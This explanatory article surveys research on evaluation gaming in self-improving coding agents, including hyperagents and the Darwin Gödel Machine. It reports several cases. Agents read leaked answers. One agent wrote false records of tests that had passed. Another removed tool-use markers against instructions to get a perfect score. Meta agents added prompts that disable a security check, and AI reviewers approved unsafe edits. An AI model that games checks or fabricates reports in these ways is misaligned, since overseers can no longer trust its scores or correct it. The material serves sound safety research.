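Agents that repeatedly optimise code often game their scores. *SpecBench* (2026) compared the scores that agents could see with their results on hidden tasks. On KernelBench, which asks for faster programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of optimisations raised the visible score without a gain on the hidden tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the share was 46.8%. These agents were optimising programs for a task and not necessarily rewriting themselves, so the figures are not estimates for hyperagents.

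*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes two examples of misleading scores in self-improving loops. In early runs, agents found stored results from earlier evaluations and read the answers. The researchers noticed because those agents passed a test that was impossible to pass without cheating. In the other example, an edit raised the score only through a change of wording and did not make the agent more precise at finding defects. Hyperagents are less exposed to this second problem because their scores come from known answers, software tests and a simulator, not from a model's opinion. But including one or two impossible tasks in the training set would be a simple way to detect leaked answers.

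### The check that a Darwin Gödel Machine defeated

The DGM's developers documented a case of gaming in 2025. The foundation model sometimes wrote a false record showing that software tests had run and passed, when it had run none. According to Sakana AI, the agent later read this record and took it as proof that its code worked.

The developers then set up a separate experiment in which the DGM had to fix this problem. Their check relied on markers that the program recorded whenever it actually used a tool. One version removed the markers, although the developers had told it not to, and got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem. This took only two edits. Another version made real progress but scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favoured the version that removed the markers.

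The developers had hidden the checking code from the agents. They found this kind of gaming more often when they left the code visible, so hiding it helped but wasn't enough. They discovered the trick by reading the record of changes. Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing such attempts needs more work.

Making the scoring code impossible to edit would not have stopped this version, because it changed the records that the code read, not the code itself. Hyperagents have less opportunity to do this because their scores depend mostly on a final answer or a robot's behavior, and much less on records the agent keeps about itself.

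### What outsiders found in the hyperagents code and logs

Zhang and colleagues discuss evaluation gaming as a risk but report no case of it in hyperagents. They recommend varied tests that people update regularly, several measures of success, and human oversight.

While preparing the experiments in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, outside researchers noticed that the containers for coding tasks still held the reference solutions and hidden tests in the stored file history. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used this material. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem and the proposed fix.

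The published coding experiments used older models, which may never have looked for the answers in the file history, so the leak is not evidence that those scores are too high. But if the test exercises had the same leak, the final test could not have shown that an agent had used it. The logs are public, so someone could search them for commands that read the file history.

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to search the released logs of several systems for edits that broke one of seven rules. The rules include that a record must match what happened and that an agent must stay within its permissions. The model reported at least one rule-breaking edit in 73.6% of hyperagent iterations, compared with 63.1% for the DGM and 84.6% for Automated Design of Agentic Systems, whose meta agent never changes. An editable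 meta agent is therefore not an obvious cause of high rates, although the systems differ in many other ways.

The 73.6% can include edits that were unintentional and did not raise a score, so it is not the share of iterations that involved cheating. The auditor also makes mistakes. In a trial with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a change consisted of ten independent harmless edits and the same error rate applied to each, the auditor would wrongly flag at least one about 48% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers designed the planted harmless edits to resemble bad ones.

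In the hyperagent logs, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation. The system discards edits to the official scoring code, so many of these findings probably involve other code that handles results, such as the agents' own performance trackers. The audit justifies reading the flagged edits, but it can't measure how much of any score came from gaming.

### Flaws that pass to later versions

A sound meta agent may detect a flaw in a task agent from its poor results and repair it. A flaw in the meta agent is harder to correct because the same flawed program makes the next edit. For example, if a meta agent's tracker leaves failed tasks out of the average, every descendant that inherits the tracker will work from inflated results, with no obvious sign that they are wrong. This risk is inferred from how the system works, and Zhang and colleagues do not report seeing it.

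Researchers have seen hyperagents inherit flaws in the task agent. For *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, they gave hyperagents programming exercises that an agent could pass only by turning off a standard security check. In both runs, the meta agent edited the task agent's prompt within three generations, adding an instruction to turn off the check.

Each evolved agent then attempted ten ordinary tasks, three times each, in which the check should have stayed on. Both agents carried over what they had learned from the bad exercises and turned the check off in all 30 of their solutions. Agents that had evolved on a harmless version of the exercises always left it on.

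The unmodified DGM was harder to affect. Its fixed prompt calls for improvements to general coding ability, and the researchers had to loosen that prompt before the flaw could appear. Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by default avoided turning off the check, although the same model wrote the unsafe instructions in the hyperagents. The fixed step that hyperagents removed had limited the DGM but apparently also protected it from the flaw.

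Further evolution does not necessarily remove such a flaw. The researchers took a contaminated agent from the modified DGM, which ran on another model, and continued its evolution on harmless exercises. The flaw still appeared in 28 of 30 solutions. Agents with the flaw could pass these exercises just as well, so selection did not favour agents without it. When the exercises penalised the flaw, it appeared in only 8 of 30 solutions.

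The audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that unwanted edits also persist in ordinary runs. At the end of a run, the best hyperagents had an average of 5.2 reported violations in their ancestry that were still active, compared with 3.5 for the DGM. Some of these violations dated from the first ten iterations. The counts depend on the same imperfect auditor, but they are consistent with a design in which each child inherits all of its parent's code.

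*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found related problems in agents that change their models, memory, tools or workflows. Some agents became less safe, gamed rewards after deployment, or created insecure tools and reused them. Changing the prompts helped only partly. Hyperagents can't change their model's weights, but they can edit their memory, tools and workflows.

Self-improvement doesn't have to make gaming worse, however. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that gaming declined across versions of AIDE² on 38 combinations of programming task and context not used in selection. Hiding the selection score from the agents may help.

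### Keeping up with the changes

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could evolve much faster than people can audit or understand them. This warning is a forecast about larger and more capable systems, since one person could still review all the audited hyperagent logs. They cover about 450 iterations, which at half an hour each would take about 225 hours, or nearly six working weeks.

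Using AI models to review changes would save time, but they can approve the wrong ones. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* gives an example from the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a system in which three AI reviewers examine each proposed change. In one run, the editing component identified an instruction to always turn off the security check as bad practice and proposed a more limited one. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the unsafe instruction remained. In other runs, all three reviewers supported turning off the check in every case because this raised the benchmark score.

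Adding human or model reviewers will not help much if they look only at scores. The hyperagents code was public, but it still contained the leaked answers in April 2026, the month after the paper came out.

### Bias in the paper-review data

A hyperagent can learn something undesirable from its data even without breaking any rules or gaming its evaluation. In paper review, a conference's decision counts as the correct answer, along with any unfair preferences that shaped it. Zhang and colleagues write that the system will "faithfully optimize" for such biases and may make their effects worse.

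A small calculation shows how accuracy can reward exaggeration. Suppose conferences accept 55% of papers on a fashionable topic and 45% of equally good papers on an unfashionable one, and a reviewer can recognise the topic but not the quality. If it copies the conferences' rates at random, it agrees with them

$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

or 50.5% of the time. If it accepts every fashionable paper and rejects all the others, it agrees 55% of the time. The higher score turns a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. Real reviewers have more information than this, and Zhang and colleagues present amplification as a risk, not as an effect they measured.

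The researchers also see a possible benefit, because an evolved reviewer can make hidden preferences explicit. People can read the criteria in its prompt and object to them. But criteria that predict human reviewers' past decisions may not be the reasons for those decisions, so the prompt may misrepresent how the reviewers think.

The foundation model can add biases. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *who evaluates the evaluator*, found that AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. Four automated reviewers accepted 2%, 29%, 43% and 81% of papers from the same AI writer, and the one that accepted 43% was a hyperagent. A reviewer's agreement with past human decisions is a poor guide to how it will treat papers unlike those in the data.

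Iacob and colleagues reduced reviewers' preference for AI-written papers by rewarding new reviewers for catching those that earlier reviewers had accepted. They report that accuracy on the human decisions stayed roughly the same. People first had to recognise the bias and then add a goal that the original data did not contain.

### Benefits, trust and the evaluator

Zhang and colleagues describe safety as a balance between what AI could contribute, such as faster scientific discovery, and the "degree of trust humans are willing to place in these systems", while people keep the risks as low as possible. They do not define it only as a guarantee or as a full understanding of the system. They say the balance depends partly on transparency and control, and concede that safeguards like theirs may become inadequate as systems grow more capable.

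This is a reasonable description of a choice society will face, but people's willingness to trust a system is weak evidence that it deserves trust. For example, people might have trusted the hyperagents' coding set-up while its containers still held the answers. Researchers who have studied self-modifying agents mostly ask for more specific protections. Wang and colleagues call for evaluation that agents cannot tamper with, reliable records of where each result came from, and continuous audits. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* argues that designers must make such agents more resistant to bad benchmarks.

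The clearest conflict between the plans for hyperagents and their safety precautions concerns the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues keep it fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming it, but hope to let it change later because a fixed evaluator may limit progress. Iacob and colleagues share that concern and consider evaluation the harder half of self-improvement.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine keeps its evaluators fixed between checkpoints. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator can replace the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system then erases the old evaluator's scores. This makes it harder for agents to gain by lowering the standard. But the choice of evaluator still depends partly on the fixed examples, so if people chose them badly, the same bias can survive every replacement.
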